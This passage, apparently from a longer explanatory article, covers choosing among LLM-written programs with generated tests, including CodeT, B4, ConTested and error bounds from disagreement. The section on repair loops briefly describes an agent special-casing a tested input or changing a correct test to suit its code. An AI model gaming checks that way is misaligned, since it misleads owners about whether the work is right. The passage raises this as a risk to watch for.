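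On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, a randomly chosen program from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model was correct 47.0% of the time. Grouping programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group raised this to 55.1%. CodeT's choice was correct 65.8% of the time, so the tests' expected values helped beyond grouping alone. The model is long out of date, but researchers still compare other methods with CodeT, for example in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

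CodeT relies on wrong programs being wrong in different ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, worked out what happens when they aren't. Suppose a share *q* of the programs are right and pass *n* tests, while a share *q′* have the same fault and pass *n′* tests. As the number of programs grows, CodeT almost always picks a right one over that faulty group if

q·n > q′·n′

and almost never does if the inequality goes the other way. Writing more programs therefore makes the result more certain, whether it is right or wrong. The simpler rule of picking the program that passes the most tests has a different weakness. It improves with more correct tests, but gets worse with more wrong programs, because one of them eventually passes enough tests by luck.

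The same paper also derives the best possible choice under certain assumptions. Let E be the table of passes and failures, x a guess at which programs are right, and y a guess at which tests are right. By Bayes' theorem,

P(x, y | E) ∝ P(E | x, y) · P(x, y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The best choice is the pair of guesses with the highest probability. To calculate it, B4 needs assumptions about four unknown rates: the share of programs that are right, the share of tests that are right, how often a wrong program passes a right test, and how often a wrong program passes a wrong test. B4 describes its uncertainty about each rate with a standard curve called a Beta distribution, which turns the calculation into a product of four easily computed terms.

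B4 assumes that a wrong program rarely passes a wrong test, because the program would have to match that test's particular mistake. This was usually true on HumanEval. The assumption helps most when few programs are correct. On competition problems where fewer than half the programs were correct, B4 picked a correct one 24.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for CodeT and 7.0% for a random choice. Averaged over all problems that had both correct and wrong programs, B4's success rate was only 6% to 8% higher than CodeT's in relative terms. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misreads a problem may write wrong tests that fit its wrong programs, the case they assume is rare.

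### A shared error that wins the vote

In *ConTested*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) found such a case in HumanEval. Two groups of *n* cars drive towards each other on an infinitely long road, and cars that meet continue unaffected. The task is to count the collisions. Every car in one group meets every car in the other, so the answer is *n*².

The highest-scoring group had 44 programs and 34 tests, for a score of 1,496. All 44 programs and 32 of the tests were wrong. Several of the programs and tests shown in the paper use n(n − 1)/2, which counts the pairs within a single group of cars. For six cars on each side, this gives 15 collisions instead of 36. The group with the correct programs had two of them and two tests, so it scored 4 and came last.

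Some systems use the same kind of agreement to filter the tests. The system in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), for instance, checks programs and tests against each other and discards tests that don't fit the consensus. This method would presumably keep the 32 wrong tests in the car problem.

A better calculation can't solve this problem. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, replaced a shortcut in B4 with an exact calculation of each program's chance of being right. With the default settings, this didn't change which program was chosen in any of 6,456 comparisons. Cai also proves that two situations with opposite right answers can produce the same table of results.

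Suppose a model writes 100 versions of the shop's shipping rule and two tests. One test expects free shipping on a single 50-euro article, and the other on two articles at 25 euros each. Of the 100 programs, 97 pass both tests, one passes only the first, one passes only the second, and one fails both. These results are the same whether the owner meant "50 or more" or "over 50". If she meant "50 or more", the 97 are probably right. If she meant "over 50", both tests are wrong, and only the program that fails both can be right.

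For two situations with these proportions, Cai's result implies that if a method uses only the table, its success rates in the two situations add up to at most 99%. A method that picks a correct program 95% of the time in one situation can therefore do so at most 4% of the time in the other. B4's default assumptions make it very unlikely that 99 of the 100 programs are wrong. This is usually reasonable, but it fails when the model has misread the task.

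Choosing among programs also works only if at least one of them is correct. In 774 of the 1,345 sets of 16 programs that Cai examined, no program passed the available held-out tests.

### Disagreement as a warning

Programs can also reveal errors without any expected values. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output is right, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a lower limit on a model's error rate. Let *e* be the chance that a program from the model gives a wrong output on a typical input, and *d* the chance that two of its programs give different outputs. A disagreement requires the first program or the second to be wrong, so d can't exceed e + e:

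d ≤ 2e, or e ≥ d/2

For example, suppose six of ten versions of the shop's rule use `>` and four use `>=`. Two versions drawn at random, with repeats allowed, disagree about a 50-euro order 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so at least 24% of the versions must be wrong about that order. The true figure is 40% or 60%, depending on what the owner meant.

Valentin and colleagues had each of 16 models write ten programs for every task in HumanEval and in MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises. They ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Differences between the outputs of a model's programs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which it made errors, and 69% of those in MBPP. With GPT-4o, writing 50 programs instead of ten raised the share by about 9 to 11 percentage points.

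The method can't detect an error that all the programs share. When the programs for a task all agreed, an average of 5% of outputs were still wrong on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks. Agreement is therefore some evidence of correctness, but not proof. Dong, Sun and colleagues describe many of MBPP's instructions as vague, which may partly explain its higher error rate. If a requirement has two acceptable readings, a disagreement isn't an error, but it shows the owner what to clarify.

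Comparing outputs can also help in choosing among candidate programs. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, take only the inputs from generated tests and compare what the programs return. A wrong expected value in a test then can't affect the choice, though a mistake shared by most of the programs still can.

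### Tests that the agent has already tried to pass

A test that guided the repair loop provides weaker evidence than the same test would if the agent had never seen it. Suppose an agent can't get a feature right, and each wrong version has a 20% chance of passing its test. If the loop allows five versions and their chances are independent, at least one passes with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The loop stops at the first version that passes the test, even if that version is wrong. Because a wrong program has five chances to pass, it gets through 67% of the time instead of 20%. If the agent eventually gets 68% of features right, and right ones always pass, a pass gives 76% confidence that the feature is right instead of 91%.

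This calculation accounts only for the chance that faulty code passes by luck. The agent also reads the test failures and changes the code to remove them, so it may fix the tested case and leave similar ones broken. In an extreme case, it could add a line that handles only a 50-euro order.

If the agent can also change the tests, as in the system by Yu and colleagues, the tests that finally pass may not be the original ones. When the tests pass, that system prompts the agent to consider strengthening them before it finishes. Strengthening the tests lowers the miss rate, but changing a correct test to suit the code raises it, so an owner would need to know which changes the agent made.

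Repair can raise p, the chance that the feature is right, while making the final pass less informative. A test the agent has not seen, run on the finished program, still has its original 20% miss rate for faults unrelated to the earlier tests. That rate holds only until someone shows the agent the result and asks for a fix.

### What an independent test adds

A test the agent never saw can still share its misreading of the requirement. In the example with ten tests and c = 0.1, nearly all the wrong features that still pass come from shared misreadings, because the tests have caught almost everything else. An eleventh, unseen test based on the same misreading leaves confidence at 95.5%. A test written by someone who reads the requirement correctly, and that misses 20% of these faults, raises confidence to 99.1%, more than any number of further tests from the original source could.

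The owner is one such source, and ConTested shows how to use her time well. It finds the test that the fewest programs pass and asks the user for the correct output. A model then tries to repair the programs that fail the corrected test, and ConTested discards any that still fail. In the car problem, the chosen test's expected output was 23 collisions for nine cars on each side. After the user changed this to 81, the correct programs passed and the 44 wrong ones failed.

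Dong, Sun and colleagues simulated the user with a reference program, which supplied an average of about 4.5 corrections per task. They also tried OpenAI's o1 as the user, to represent a novice who makes more mistakes. GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and the original tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, as measured by hidden reference tests.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
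| GPT-3.5 alone | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| CodeT | 78.1 | 71.9 |
| ConTested, corrections from o1 | 92.5 | 74.3 |
| ConTested, corrections from a reference program | 93.7 | 83.9 |

On HumanEval, o1 was almost as good as the reference program, and only 8.6% of its expected outputs were wrong. On MBPP, 48.3% were wrong, and most of the advantage over CodeT disappeared. A stronger model can evidently correct a weaker one's mistakes when the requirement is clear, but it too has to guess when the requirement is vague.

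Twelve people, half of them doctoral students and half professional developers, also tried ConTested on 40 tasks. When they corrected tests, 91.3% of the resulting programs were right, compared with 87.5% when they corrected a generated program directly and 70.0% when they wrote the code themselves. Correcting tests took an average of 100 seconds per task, compared with 159 seconds for correcting a program. The tasks were short functions whose outputs a person could work out, so these times don't apply to a whole application.

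Existing software can also supply expected results. If the shop is replacing an older system, the owner can run last year's orders through both and compare the shipping charges. The old system may have faults, but they are unlikely to match the agent's misreading. People who write tests without seeing the agent's code or tests are another independent source, if they know more than the requirement document contains. ARC's document left out the rule against duplicate passports, so a tester relying only on it could have missed the rule as easily as the agent did.
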